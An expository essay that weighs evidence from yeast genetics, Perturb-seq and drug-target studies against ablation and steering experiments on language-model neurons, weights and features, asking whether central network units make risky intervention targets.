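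Genes without a duplicate are more likely to be essential, but buffering by duplicates may not be the only reason. He and Zhang counted how many essential partners each gene's protein had, ignoring whether the gene itself was essential. Genes with a duplicate had 0.89 on average and genes without one had 1.01, compared with 0.94 in randomly rewired networks. This suggests that duplicated genes have slightly less important functions to begin with. The difference is small, however, so buffering could still explain much of why they are less often essential.

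### Essential genes and pleiotropic genes

A gene can be essential without being pleiotropic. One of the essential groups that Zotenko and colleagues found is the Dam1 complex, which attaches chromosomes to the fibres that pull them apart when a yeast cell divides. Without it the cell can't divide properly and dies, but the complex has no other known job. Death affects every trait, so the relevant test for side effects is whether a milder disturbance would change anything besides chromosome attachment.

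The human gene TYK2 is pleiotropic but not essential. Moonen, Claringbould and colleagues (2026), in *Genome-scale mapping of variant, enhancer and gene function*, linked this gene to a stretch of DNA associated with inflammatory bowel disease and ankylosing spondylitis, an inflammation of the spine. When they reduced TYK2 activity in T cells, a type of immune cell, the activity of a set of genes that respond to viral infection also changed. Yet people with a variant that lowers TYK2 activity are less likely to develop Crohn's disease, and people born with no working copy can survive, although they are more prone to some infections.

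He and Zhang's model shows why a hub could be essential without having many functions. If a protein has 40 partners but the cell depends on only one of those interactions, losing the other 39 does not explain why deleting the protein is lethal. He and Zhang argue that essentiality probably does not come from the sum of many small effects across a protein's interactions.

Hubs tend to be somewhat more pleiotropic than other proteins. *Chromatin Regulation and Gene Centrality Are Essential for Controlling Fitness Pleiotropy* looked at how deleting a gene affects yeast's growth under different conditions. It found a correlation of 0.232 between a protein's degree and its pleiotropy, and notes that two earlier studies found similarly weak links in different data. In pooled two-hybrid screens of yeast, degree did not correlate with essentiality, but deleting the gene for a protein with more partners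 tended to affect more traits. Deleting a hub could therefore cause more side effects than deleting another protein, even if hubs were no more likely to be essential.

### The omnigenic model

Geneticists have also found that most traits depend on very many genes. In a genome-wide association study, they look for DNA variants that are more common in people with a trait. For a typical trait, the strongest variants explain only a small part of the inherited variation, and thousands of others have tiny effects. Subirana-Granés and colleagues cite an estimate that, if the human genome is divided into stretches of a million letters, at least 71 per cent of them contribute to the inherited risk of schizophrenia.

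The omnigenic model, which Boyle and colleagues proposed in 2017, explains this through gene regulation. A small set of core genes affects the trait directly. Almost every other gene active in the relevant cells can influence the core genes through the network, and so has a small indirect effect. Under the model, these "peripheral" genes account for nearly all inherited variation in a typical trait because there are so many of them. "Peripheral" describes a gene's relation to one trait, not its position in the network, so a peripheral gene can be a hub.

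A later version of the model, which *Twelve years of GWAS discoveries for osteoporosis and related traits* summarises, assumes that the expected value of a trait is a linear function of each core gene's activity:

y = c + γ₁x₁ + γ₂x₂ + …

Here y is the trait, c is a constant, xⱼ is the activity of core gene j, and γⱼ is how strongly that gene affects the trait. If raising a peripheral gene by one unit changes core gene j by βⱼ, the trait changes by β₁γ₁ + β₂γ₂ + …. If a regulator raises twenty core genes by 0.1 each and every γⱼ is 1, the trait rises by 2. If half are 1 and half are −1, the effects cancel and the trait stays the same. A hub can therefore disturb many genes without affecting a particular trait, although the same changes may affect another trait.

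*GWAS of three molecular traits highlights core genes and pathways* found that even the level of urate, a fairly simple molecular trait, can depend on a huge number of variants. So combining several processes may not be the only reason a disease such as diabetes involves many genes. Studies of gene activity also fit the model. According to *Genome-wide aggregated trans-effects on risk of type 1 diabetes*, about 70 per cent of the inherited variation in a typical gene's activity comes from variants elsewhere in the genome, each with a small effect. The paper uses the term "peripheral master regulators" for genes that influence several core genes.

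*Genetics of trans-regulatory variation in gene expression* found that, in yeast, 90 per cent of the distant effects it detected came from a few hotspots, places in the genome where a variant changes the activity of many genes elsewhere. Some hotspots changed the activity of most genes in the genome. The paper leaves open whether human cells have the same pattern.

### Switching down one gene at a time

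Perturb-seq measures how far the effects of a change in one gene spread. Researchers reduce the activity of a different gene in each group of cells (a knockdown), then measure the activity of thousands of genes in every cell. In *Mapping information-rich genotype-phenotype landscapes with genome-scale Perturb-seq* (2022), Replogle, Saunders and colleagues did this for nearly every active gene in a line of human leukaemia cells. A typical knockdown reduced the target's activity by about 85 per cent, so its effect is more like a strong drug's than a deletion's.

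Of 9,608 knockdowns, 31 per cent detectably changed the cell's overall gene activity, compared with 2 per cent of controls. Knocking down an essential gene did so 87 per cent of the time. But about a quarter of the knockdowns that changed gene activity (771) had almost no effect on growth, so many genes influence the state of a cell without being needed for its growth or survival.

Genes with strong effects were more likely to belong to core protein complexes, which fits the evidence from yeast. They were also more active before knockdown. Knocking down different members of the same complex usually had similar effects, with a median correlation of 0.61 between pairs, compared with 0.10 for all pairs of genes.

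Knowing that a gene belongs to an essential complex is not enough to predict what knocking it down will do. The Integrator complex, which cells need, helps to make small RNA molecules used in splicing, the cutting and joining of genetic messages. Knocking down the members that form its backbone or do its cutting disrupted splicing badly, but knocking down any of four other members, including C7orf26, a gene whose function was unknown, did not.

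The effects also depended on the type of cell. When Replogle and colleagues repeated the experiment in retinal cells, the effects of the same knockdown had a median correlation of 0.23 with those in leukaemia cells, compared with 0.50 between two experiments on leukaemia cells measured two days apart.

Moonen and colleagues ran a similar experiment on T cells from three healthy donors. Of 7,300 knockdowns, 81 per cent changed the activity of at least one gene, but only 12 per cent changed that of more than ten. The 81 per cent is probably too high, because the researchers accepted a false-discovery rate of 10 per cent. With an average of about 13 changed genes per knockdown, that allows roughly one falsely identified gene per knockdown. The 12 per cent is more reliable. It is well below the 30 per cent of knockdowns that changed the activity of more than ten genes in leukaemia cells, but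 the two studies used different statistical tests, and knockdowns were less effective in T cells.

The widest effects in T cells came from TAF genes, whose proteins help cells start reading other genes, and from IL2RG, which encodes part of the receptor for a signal that makes T cells multiply. A gene can therefore have wide effects whether its function is general or matters mainly to immune cells.

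Knockdowns altered an average of 13 of the roughly 8,000 genes measured. If every change spread through the whole network with noticeable strength, most knockdowns would have altered thousands. The result is still compatible with the omnigenic model, which requires only small effects, many of them too weak for these experiments to detect.

Moonen and colleagues also tried to trace how far the effects of disease-linked DNA could spread. They started with 89 genes that such DNA regulates. Knocking down 41 of them detectably affected 815 genes in total. They then added every gene that responded to knocking down one of those 815, which brought the network to 56 per cent of all the genes they tested.

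This supports the omnigenic model less than it appears to. *Latent causal diffusions for single-cell perturbation modeling* explains that Perturb-seq measures total effects, including those that pass through intermediate genes. A gene that appears only at the second step must therefore respond to the original knockdown too weakly for the experiment to detect, or not at all. A causal-effect graph of features similarly measures total effects, so counting everything within two steps of a feature would exaggerate its reach in the same way.

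## What happens when central units are removed from a language model

Biologists learned that yeast has essential hubs by deleting its genes one at a time. Researchers have run similar experiments on language models, removing parts of a trained model and measuring how much worse it performs. Some models collapse after losing only a few units. But most of these experiments removed neurons, weights or coordinates of the residual stream instead of features, and the vital units may be vital for reasons other than their connections.

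### Hub coordinates in Qwen2.5

Zheng, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Neural Topology of Large Language Models*, looked for hubs in Qwen2.5, Alibaba's family of open models. Their "neurons" are single coordinates of the hidden state, also called the residual stream vector. The smallest model, with 0.5 billion parameters, has 896 coordinates in each layer, and the largest, with 14 billion, has 5,120. The edge between two coordinates is the correlation between their values across the tokens of a text, and a hub is a coordinate with a high degree, meaning strong correlations with many others. The hubs hardly changed from one text to the next. Of the 50 coordinates with the highest average degree, nearly 40 ranked as hubs in every text.

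The researchers then set 1 per cent of the coordinates in the middle layer to zero at every token and gave the models MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with four options per question. Zeroing random coordinates reduced accuracy by less than 1 per cent. Zeroing the coordinates with the highest activations reduced it by at least 20 per cent, and zeroing the hubs reduced it the most in all five models.

| Qwen2.5 model | Drop in accuracy after zeroing hubs | Starting accuracy, if the model fell to 25 per cent |
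|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 45.4% | 46% |
| 1.5B | 57.5% | 59% |
| 3B | 61.6% | 65% |
| 7B | 66.6% | 75% |
| 14B | 69.8% | 83% |

These drops are probably relative to each model's starting score, not percentage points. In another experiment, the 1.5B model still scored just over 51 per cent after a reported drop of 11.73 per cent. If the drops are relative, the model started at about 58 per cent, and a drop of 57.5 per cent would leave it at 25 per cent, the score expected from guessing. If they are percentage points, it started at about 63 per cent and ended at 5 or 6 per cent. A model can score below chance if it stops giving valid answers, but the relative reading gives plausible starting scores for all five models, as the last column shows.

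On that reading, zeroing the hubs reduced every model to chance performance. The drop is bigger for larger models only because they scored higher to begin with, so it is not evidence that larger models depend more on their hubs.

Low-degree coordinates mattered much less. When Zheng and colleagues zeroed the 10 per cent of coordinates with the lowest degree, the 1.5B model lost only 2.86 per cent of its accuracy.

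However, zeroing a coordinate is different from removing a feature. A feature's direction usually has components along many coordinates, so zeroing one coordinate removes a little of many features. A random 1 per cent of coordinates holds, on average, 1 per cent of the squared length of any direction, which may be why removing them had so little effect. The edges are also only associations, because coordinates in the same layer are entries in one vector and do not act on each other within that layer.

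Removing units that are active together does not always do much harm. In *Brain-Inspired Exploration of Functional Networks and Key Neurons in Large Language Models*, Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025) found ten groups of such units among the 9,216 values that GPT-2's MLP blocks write to the residual stream. They silenced one group at a time while the model sorted news stories by topic, which it normally did with 86 per cent accuracy. Silencing any one of four groups reduced accuracy greatly, to 68 per cent for a group of only 15 units and 57 per cent for a group of 36. Silencing any one of the other six, including the largest, which had 72 units, reduced accuracy by about two percentage points or less.

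Silencing all ten groups at once, which make up less than 2 per cent of the units, reduced accuracy to 56 per cent, whereas silencing a random 15 per cent of units left it at 85 per cent. A similar intervention in Qwen2.5-3B reduced accuracy on the same task from 72 per cent to zero. Zero is well below chance, so the model had stopped producing usable answers.

### Massive activations

A few extremely large values might explain much of the damage in Qwen2.5. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) found such values, called massive activations, in many models. In LLaMA2-7B, the largest was about 2,600, while a typical activation was about 0.2. Up to four massive activations appeared at a time, always in the same two coordinates, on the first token and on the first full stop or line break.

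When the researchers set these four values to zero in one early layer, the model could no longer predict text, and its average accuracy on five sets of questions fell from 69 to 37 per cent. When they instead set the values to their averages over a sample of text, accuracy stayed at 69 per cent. The model depends on these values, but they act as a constant, or bias, and carry almost no information about the input text.

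The constant values of the massive activations seem to help the model control attention. Each attention head divides a fixed total of attention among the tokens so far, even when none of them is useful. In layers after the massive activations appear, most attention goes to the tokens that hold them. Setting the values to zero probably shifts that attention to other tokens and adds unwanted information to the residual stream.

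A massive activation could also turn coordinates into hubs by distorting their correlations. Suppose a text has 500 tokens, and two coordinates vary independently with a standard deviation of 1 on every token except the first. On the first token, one coordinate is 1,000 and the other is 20. Their correlation over the whole text is about 0.67, entirely because of that token. Any coordinate with an unusual value on the first token would likewise be connected to the massive one by an edge. This would also explain why the hubs barely changed between texts, since massive activations stay in the same coordinates.

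One result counts against this explanation. If massive activations caused all the damage, choosing coordinates by their activation should have picked out the same ones and done as much harm, but in every model it did less. The ranking might have missed some massive activations, for example if it treated large negative values as low. Zheng and colleagues only set the hubs to zero, and setting them to their average values instead would help to settle the question. If accuracy recovered, the hubs would be supplying a constant, and if it stayed low, the model would need the information they carry.

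Whether a removed unit's activation is replaced with zero or with its average also affects which units count as hubs in a causal-effect graph. Zeroing a massive activation disturbs almost everything downstream, which would give the unit a very high degree, but replacing it with its average changes almost nothing and would leave the unit with hardly any edges.

### Critical neurons and super weights

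Qin, Yu and colleagues (2025) found in *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs* that silencing as few as three neurons can make a large model useless. They tested 21 models using perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts real text. A perplexity of 10 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. Silencing three neurons in Qwen2.5-72B raised its perplexity from 10 to about 22,000, and the model then scored zero on all seven benchmarks tested. The paper's abstract links a rise of 20 orders of magnitude to a 72B model, but that figure comes from the much smaller Gemma-7B.

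Qwen2.5-32B was less fragile. It did not meet the researchers' definition of collapse until 45 neurons had been removed, and even then its perplexity rose only from 7 to about 100.

These critical neurons can compensate for one another. In Llama-3.2-3B, silencing all four raised perplexity from 13 to nearly 390,000, but silencing any one of them left it below 14, and silencing any three raised it to no more than about 30. A screen that removed one neuron at a time would therefore miss all four, just as single-gene deletions miss yeast genes that are lethal only in combination. Kendiukhov's feature triplets in Geneformer showed the opposite pattern, with joint effects smaller than the sum of the separate ones.

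Super weights are even smaller units, each a single number among a model's billions of weights. Mengxia Yu and colleagues named them and traced massive activations back to them. In *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026) set the published super weights to zero in five models, and perplexity rose by orders of magnitude in all of them. In OLMo-7B, it rose from about 10 to 42,000. Accuracy on a set of multiple-choice science questions fell only from 73 to 60 per cent, probably because choosing among fixed answers is easier than writing fluent text.

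A weight's size is not enough to identify it as a super weight. Subramanian and colleagues zeroed the largest weights in five other models and found no measurable effect. They conclude that super weights are not universal, but their method may have missed them. Qin and colleagues found small sets of critical neurons in the instruction-tuned versions of three of those models, Llama-3.2-1B, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-1.5B.

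Critical neurons, super weights and massive activations may be parts of one mechanism. The super weights are in the last matrix of an MLP block, and most of the critical neurons are outputs of that same matrix. Its output is added to the residual stream, so a super weight could produce an extreme value at a critical neuron, and that value would then appear in the stream as a massive activation.

Qin and colleagues argue that the critical neurons are not just outliers, because the collapse was the same at three levels of numerical precision. This rules out rounding errors but not outliers, since a neuron can have an extreme value at any precision. Their better evidence is that silencing up to 1,000 neurons with the highest activations did much less harm than silencing the critical few. A link between the critical neurons and massive activations is therefore plausible but unproven.

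### Removing features for names

Removing features has had much smaller effects. In *From Correlation to Cause*, Munigety (2026) gave GPT-2 small (124 million parameters) prompts such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the correct continuation is "Mary". Munigety trained an SAE on the model's layer 9 activations at the last token of such prompts and found features that were strongly active when a particular name was the answer.

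The main measure was the logit difference, the model's score for the correct name minus its score for the other one. Ablating a single name feature reduced this difference by an average of 0.67, from a baseline of about 3.7, on prompts where that name was the answer. It had almost no effect on other prompts. Ablating fifteen name features together reduced the average difference from 3.71 to 3.33. The model still chose the correct name 98.4 per cent of the time, down from 100 per cent.

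This is weaker evidence of robustness than it sounds. Each feature serves one name, so on a prompt whose answer is "Mary", removing the features for Tom, Jane and a dozen others should make little difference. Accuracy was 98.4 per cent after the first feature was removed, and removing the other fourteen didn't change it. The fifteen features also accounted for only 31 per cent of the variance in the activations at that point, so the rest of the vector may still have contained the name. Although GPT-2 can do without these features, they were narrow ones chosen for their selectivity, so the experiment doesn't show whether it can do without a hub.

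The damage from ablating even a single feature depends on the prompt. When Munigety reworded the sentences, the name features remained strongly active, but the average effect of ablating one fell from 0.89 to 0.42. For the feature representing the name Sid, the effect fell by about nine-tenths. An ablation score from one kind of prompt can therefore be a poor predictor of a feature's importance on other prompts.

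### Redundancy and self-repair

A model can keep working after an ablation because of redundancy or self-repair. In redundancy, several parts already carry the same information, so the rest still carry it when one is removed. In self-repair, later parts change their behaviour after the removal and make up for some of the loss.

Munigety attributes the GPT-2 result to redundant pathways. This is plausible because attention heads in later layers can still copy the name from its original position in the sentence, which the ablation did not affect. One such head, in layer 10, contributes to the answer in the intact model.

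Self-repair can come from an attention head that normally suppresses the correct answer. Munigety found a head in layer 10 that suppresses the correct name in the intact model, so it is not a backup in the ordinary sense, though Munigety called it one. It would still soften the effect of an ablation if it suppressed the name less when the model already favoured that name only weakly.

Normalisation can also compensate for a removed feature, without any part of the model having learned to do so. Suppose a stream vector has a component of 3 along one feature and 4 along another at right angles to it. Its length is 5, so dividing by the length makes the second component 0.8. If someone ablates the first feature, the length falls to 4 and the second component becomes 1 after division, which gives the remaining feature 25 per cent more influence on the next block.

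A researcher can distinguish self-repair from a feature mattering less by ablating the feature twice, once normally and once with all later parts frozen at their original outputs. If the logit difference falls by 2 with the later parts frozen but by only 0.7 without freezing, self-repair has restored 1.3. If it falls by 0.7 both times, the later parts have not compensated, and the feature mattered less. Munigety did not run this comparison, so the GPT-2 result does not show how much self-repair took place.

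Both effects make removal an unreliable test of centrality. A feature can influence hundreds of others and still look unimportant when removed if the model can reach the same answer without it.

### An early test of feature centrality

A small exploratory project in 2024 directly compared centrality with damage, using SAE features from layer 7 of GPT-2 small. The prompts asked which sport a famous athlete plays. The project linked two features if their contributions to the correct answer rose and fell together across the prompts. It then steered features negatively, one at a time, and recorded the probability of the correct answer.

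Betweenness explained up to 15 per cent of the variation in that probability. Degree never explained more than 4 per cent, and its effect was not statistically significant at any dose. This resembles the finding that bottlenecks matter more than hubs in yeast gene regulation, but the resemblance may be superficial. The edges in this graph were correlations between features in a single layer, so a path through it is not a route that information takes through the model.

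The link with betweenness was significant only at intermediate doses. The weakest steering barely affected the answers, while the strongest reduced the probability of the correct answer almost to zero, whichever feature was steered. Even at the best dose, betweenness explained only 15 per cent of the variation. The project covered one narrow task in one small model, so its results justify testing betweenness further but are too limited to rely on.

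### From removal to a modest push

Like yeast, language models have units they cannot work without. This gives only limited support to premise 3 of the argument against central targets, that a model's features form a network with central nodes in the same sense as a cell's. The vital units in these experiments were mostly coordinates, neurons and weights rather than features. At least some matter because they supply a constant, which is quite unlike the role of a protein in an essential complex. The experiments on features found no essential hub, but the name features were not chosen for their centrality, and the 2024 project was too small to settle the matter.

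Even if an SAE feature did prove essential, that would not tell a developer how much harm a small push along it would do. Qin and colleagues multiplied the activations of the critical neurons in two 70B models by different factors and measured perplexity:

| Activation multiplied by | Llama-3.3-70B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1,296 | 12.5 |
| 1 (unchanged) | 5.54 | 7.97 |
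| 0.8 | 5.52 | 7.90 |
| 0.5 | 6.09 | 9.91 |
| 0.3 | 2,194 | 11,940 |
| 0 | 3,850,230 | 21,948 |
| −1 | 25.8 | 126 |

Reducing the activations by a fifth did no measurable harm, and halving them did only a little. Both models collapsed somewhere between 0.5 and 0.3 times the original activations. A developer who knew only the result of setting the activations to zero would have greatly overestimated the harm of a small reduction.

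The harm also does not simply grow with the size of the change. Multiplying an activation by −1 moves it twice as far as setting it to zero, but did far less damage. Perhaps the magnitude of these activations matters more than their sign. Multiplying by 5 ruined Llama's predictions but raised the other model's perplexity by only about 50%, so the effect of removing these neurons does not reliably predict the effect of amplifying them.

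However, small changes to vital units are not always safe. Subramanian and colleagues trained only the 100 top-ranked super weights in OLMo-1B and froze everything else. The model's accuracy on science questions fell from 61 to 25 per cent, which is about chance. When they trained 4,096 randomly chosen weights in the same kind of layer, accuracy rose to 64 per cent. Training differs from steering in that it changes a weight for every input, but in this case the most important weights were much worse places to intervene than random ones.

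Perplexity and exam scores also miss many side effects of steering. They measure whether a model can still predict text or answer questions, but steering can change a model's behaviour while its writing stays fluent. If steering a feature made a model agree with whatever the user claimed, its perplexity on encyclopedia articles might hardly change.

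## Drug targets, centrality and side effects

Premise 2 of the argument against central targets is that perturbing more important nodes causes more side effects. Removal experiments are a poor test of this, because removing a node can kill the organism, and death affects every trait. Drug research offers a better test, because most drugs change the activity of a few proteins in a living person, and drug labels list what else happened to people who took them.

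### Four questions about a protein

Someone choosing a protein as a drug target has to ask whether a molecule can change the protein's activity, whether that change would treat the disease, and whether it would be safe. Knowing whether the protein is central in a network doesn't settle these questions.

Druggability concerns only the first question. Most drugs are small molecules that fit into a pocket on a protein, so a protein with a suitable pocket is druggable even if changing its activity would be useless or dangerous. For example, many molecules accidentally block the hERG channel, which helps heart muscle reset after each beat. Drug companies routinely test for this because it can cause a fatal heart rhythm. By contrast, the transcription factor MYC has many interaction partners and drives many cancers, but it lacks a good pocket, and chemists have struggled for decades to make a drug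 against it.

*Genetic evidence informs the direction of therapeutic modulation in drug development* (2025) treats a causal role in the disease, druggability and safety as separate requirements. It adds a fourth, the direction of the effect, because a drug developer must know whether to activate or inhibit the target. Anyone steering a model must likewise choose the sign of α. Druggability is hardly an issue in a model, because any vector can be added to the residual stream. Statistics about drug targets cover only the proteins that chemists have reached, so they may be a poor guide to features that resemble MYC.

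### On-target and off-target side effects

An on-target side effect comes from the protein a drug is meant to act on, and an off-target side effect comes from another protein it also binds. The cancer drug erlotinib often causes a rash, which is an on-target side effect. It blocks EGFR, a receptor that stimulates cell growth, and healthy skin cells depend on EGFR too. The hay fever drug terfenadine had an off-target side effect. It worked by blocking a histamine receptor, but when it built up in the blood it also blocked hERG, and regulators withdrew it in the late 1990s.

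Off-target and on-target side effects need different solutions. Fexofenadine, which replaced terfenadine, blocks the same histamine receptor but has little effect on hERG. But a drug that bound only EGFR would still cause the rash. Premise 2 is mainly about on-target side effects, because a target's connections can spread a disturbance only after something has disturbed the target.

The distinction is harder to apply to real drug records. Minikel and Nelson (2025), in *Human genetic evidence enriched for side effects of approved drugs*, give the example of topiramate, a migraine drug that acts on the sodium channel encoded by the gene SCN5A. Variants of this gene are associated with irregular heartbeat, which is also a listed side effect of the drug. Databases list SCN5A as a target, so the side effect counts as on-target. But this channel works mainly in the heart, and topiramate presumably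 relieves migraine through its effects in the brain, so a stricter definition would count the side effect as off-target.

A drug can bind an extra protein without causing harm. *Safetyome and specialized panels for over 3,000 phenotypes* (2026) notes that disrupting a protein on the standard lists of off-targets may have little or no adverse effect, partly because other pathways compensate. The number of proteins a drug binds is therefore a crude measure of its risk.

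### Essential targets and the number of side effects

The most direct test of premise 2 is *Target Essentiality and Centrality Characterize Drug Side Effects* (Wang, Thijssen and Yu, 2013). Wang and colleagues started with 996 drugs and their 4,199 side effects from SIDER, a database compiled from drug labels. These drugs had 647 human protein targets between them, and the analysis covered the 645 approved drugs with at least one known target. They called a target essential if disrupting the equivalent mouse gene kills the animal before or after birth, or if a screen had found that human breast cells need the gene.

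They then modelled the expected number of side effects, μ, as

log μ = β₀ + βX

Here X is a property of the drug's targets, such as how many of them are essential, and β₀ and β are constants fitted to the data. Adding one unit to X multiplies the expected number of side effects by e^β. If β = 0.17, for example, each additional essential target multiplies that number by 1.19.

| Property of the targets (X) | β | p | Change in side effects |
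|---|---|---|---|
| Number of targets | 0.045 | 0.003 | 5% more per target |
| Number of essential targets | 0.17 | 0.00002 | 19% more per essential target |
| Number of targets, in drugs with no essential target | 0.004 | 0.93 | 0.4% more per target |
| Degree of the target | 0.31 | 0.04 | More with higher degree |
| Number of bottleneck targets | 0.21 | 0.006 | 23% more per bottleneck |
| Share of binding sites that the target's partners have in common | 1.5 | 0.0001 | 4.5 times as many if all are shared as if none are |

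Wang and colleagues conclude that the number of essential targets determines a drug's side effects and the total number does not. The first claim has better support than the second. The coefficient for non-essential targets is 0.004 with a p-value of 0.93, which implies a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly −0.09 to 0.09. This range includes 0.045, the coefficient for all targets, so the data do not rule out some effect from non-essential targets. The interval for essential targets is about 0.09 to 0.25, which suggests that they matter more.

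To test degree, the researchers used only drugs with a single, non-essential target, so that neither the number of targets nor their essentiality could explain the result. The degree result is therefore the best evidence that centrality itself matters, but with a p-value of 0.04 it is also the weakest statistically. The coefficient of 0.31 can hardly mean 36 per cent more side effects for each extra partner, since a target with ten partners would then cause 16 times as many as a target with one. The researchers probably grouped the degrees or used a logarithmic scale.

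A bottleneck here is a protein in the top 20 per cent by betweenness. The test counted each drug's bottleneck targets, and a drug may have several, so it probably didn't separate the effect of betweenness from the effects of the number of targets or their essentiality. The result also held with cut-offs of 5, 10 and 40 per cent, and the main findings held for cancer drugs and other drugs separately.

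A drug that blocks a protein's binding site could break all of the protein's interactions at once if every partner binds there, but may disrupt only a few if the partners bind at different sites. A hub's partners tend to share sites less, so a drug can sometimes disturb only part of what the hub does. Standard steering is more like blocking a shared site, because every later part of the model that reads the feature's direction receives the change.

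Wang and colleagues also report that drugs had far fewer side effects if their targets were close in the network to genes for the disease they treat. This comparison is unreliable. The close group had only 12 drugs, while the other had 319. The researchers drew 1,000 small random samples from each group and tested the sample medians as if they were independent observations, but resampling the same 12 drugs adds no evidence about other drugs.

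### The limits of drug labels

All these results depend on the number of side effects a drug's label lists, not on how much harm the drug does. Nausea and a fatal heart rhythm each add one to the count. Wang and colleagues point out that drugs with more listed side effects are more likely to list death. But a longer list is more likely to include any particular side effect, so this doesn't show that the count measures severity.

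The lists are also long. In Minikel and Nelson's version of the SIDER data, 567 drugs had 64,481 listed side effects, or about 114 each, and nausea was listed for more than 500 drugs. Some entries are coincidences, and others are symptoms of the disease the drug treats. Newer drugs have more listed side effects than older ones, which may be due as much to changes in reporting as to changes in the drugs.

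Such errors would often hide a real relationship, but they could also create a false one. If doctors had monitored drugs with well-studied targets more closely, those drugs would have longer lists of side effects, and biologists would also have recorded more interaction partners for the targets. Wang and colleagues reduced study bias by accepting an interaction only if it came from a high-quality large-scale experiment or at least two publications, though the second route still favours well-studied proteins. They also used the median number of side effects at each value of X, which does not show how much individual drugs vary. They did not separate intended targets from unintended ones, so the results do not show how much of the harm came from acting on the intended targets.

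### Whether drug targets are hubs

If hubs made bad targets, we might expect few successful drugs to act on them. *Structure of Protein Interaction Networks and Their Implications on Drug Design* (Hase, Tanaka and colleagues, 2009) looked for drug targets in a network of 3,023 human proteins. Targets averaged 4.74 partners, slightly more than the average of 4.06 for all proteins. They were most common among proteins with 6 to 30 partners and almost absent among those with more than 30. The best-connected target, with 41 partners, was Src, which the leukaemia drug dasatinib inhibits.

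Hase and colleagues suggest that proteins with very many interaction partners are poor drug targets because disrupting one could disable many poorly connected proteins that depend on it. However, they used no data on side effects, and few proteins have more than 30 partners, so the shortage of drug targets among these proteins is weak evidence that targeting them is dangerous.

Cheng, Jia and colleagues reached what looks like the opposite result in *Quantitative network mapping of the human kinome interactome reveals new clues* (2014). They studied kinases, enzymes that switch other proteins on or off by attaching a phosphate group, in three networks. The first recorded which kinases act on which proteins, the second physical binding, and the third binding for which structural data exist. In each, they counted the top 20 per cent of proteins by degree as hubs. The odds ratios below compare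 each group's odds of being a hub with the odds for the other proteins in the network.

| Group | Share that are hubs (binding) | Odds ratio (binding) | Odds ratio (kinase action) | Odds ratio (structural) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kinases that drugs target | 72% | 10.2 | 16.9 | 7.8 |
| All kinases | 45% | 3.4 | 16.4 | 3.0 |
| All drug targets | 28% | 1.6 | 1.9 | 2.2 |
| Proteins involved in adverse drug reactions | 28% | 1.5 | 2.2 | 2.2 |

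The largest odds ratios are weak evidence about drug targets in general. In a network of kinases and the proteins they act on, every edge starts at a kinase, so the hubs will almost inevitably be kinases. For all drug targets, the odds ratios are only about 2.

This is compatible with Hase and colleagues' findings. The most connected 20 per cent of proteins in their network would probably include most of those with 6 to 30 partners, so many of these would count as hubs under Cheng and colleagues' definition. Both studies suggest that drug targets are somewhat better connected than average, although Hase and colleagues add that very few are extremely well connected.

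Proteins involved in adverse reactions made up 4.7 per cent of the hubs in the binding network and 3.2 per cent of the other proteins. They were no more likely to be hubs than drug targets as a whole were, and useful drugs act on many of those targets. These results support a much milder claim than the one Cheng and colleagues draw from the last row of the table, which is that using hubs as targets carries a high risk of adverse reactions.

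Piñero, Gonzalez-Perez and colleagues (2018), in *Network, Transcriptomic and Genomic Features Differentiate Genes Relevant for Drug Response*, compared drug targets with and without a link to side effects. Just over half of the 1,934 targets had one. Targets linked to side effects were 4.2 times as common as expected among hubs whose connections are spread evenly across many groups of proteins. The other targets were 1.7 times as common as expected, which was not statistically significant. The centrality of drug targets therefore came mostly from those linked to side effects, as premise 2 would predict.

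The way they identified these links weakens the result. They took the side effects of known drugs and looked up genes that a database associates with the same symptoms or diseases, so a target could count as linked to a side effect even if no drug acting on it had caused that side effect. Heavily studied proteins could also have more recorded disease associations and interaction partners because they have been studied more.

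### Approved drugs and popular protein families

Regulators reject drugs whose harms outweigh their benefits, so studies of approved drugs may underestimate the risk of a central target. Suppose half of the drugs aimed at hubs prove too harmful to approve, compared with a fifth of those aimed at other proteins. The approved drugs in the two groups could then have similar side effects, even though hubs were much riskier targets.

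Ferolito, Horimoto and colleagues (2026), in *A genomic-led strategy to anticipate drug safety effects*, found signs of this filtering. They used genetic data to predict the adverse effects of changing each protein's activity. Targets of drugs in phase 1, the first stage of human testing, had a median of 14 predicted adverse effects, compared with 4 for targets of approved drugs. The study did not follow the same drugs from one stage to the next, so some of the difference could be because companies are now trying riskier or less familiar targets.

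Viacava Follis (2021), in *Centrality of drug targets in protein networks*, found that targets of approved, selective drugs were more central than a broader set of targets under investigation. If centrality were a major reason for rejection, the approved drugs' targets should have been less central. Central proteins may be more effective targets, which would help drugs against them win approval despite any extra risk. However, biologists also study a target more closely once a drug against it is approved, which could raise its recorded degree.

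The choice of protein families also affects the statistics. *Structural and Functional View of Polypharmacology* (Moya-García, Adeyelu and colleagues, 2017) cites figures showing that four families account for 44 per cent of human drug targets: ion channels (19 per cent), G protein-coupled receptors (12 per cent), kinases (10 per cent) and nuclear receptors (3 per cent). Companies often return to proteins that they already know how to drug. Yıldırım and colleagues mapped approved drugs to their targets in 2007 and found an overabundance of "follow-on" drugs, which act on the same proteins as earlier drugs.

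Kinases tend to be hubs, whereas Piñero and colleagues found that G protein-coupled receptors, which carry signals into the cell from outside, do not seem to be central. A sample with many kinase drugs will therefore make targets look more central than one with many receptor drugs. But the choice of family cannot fully explain the centrality of drug targets, since Viacava Follis found that targets of approved drugs were also more central than other proteins of the same class.

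Moya-García and colleagues found that drug targets had higher betweenness than random proteins, and that proteins linked to side effects had higher betweenness still. But the 81 groups of related protein parts in which drug targets were most concentrated also occupied central positions, and proteins in these groups were less likely to be linked to side effects. This combination is unexpected given premise 2, and it suggests that some central proteins may be fairly safe to target.

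### Human genetics

Genetic data can show how much people depend on a gene, whether or not a drug exists for it. Some DNA variants disable one copy of a gene. If having only one working copy is harmful, people with such variants tend to have fewer children, and the variants become rare. Geneticists measure this with a constraint score:

constraint score = disabling variants observed / disabling variants expected

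If mutation rates predict 50 different disabling variants in a sample and only 5 appear, the score is 10 per cent. A low score means the gene is highly constrained, or intolerant of loss of function.

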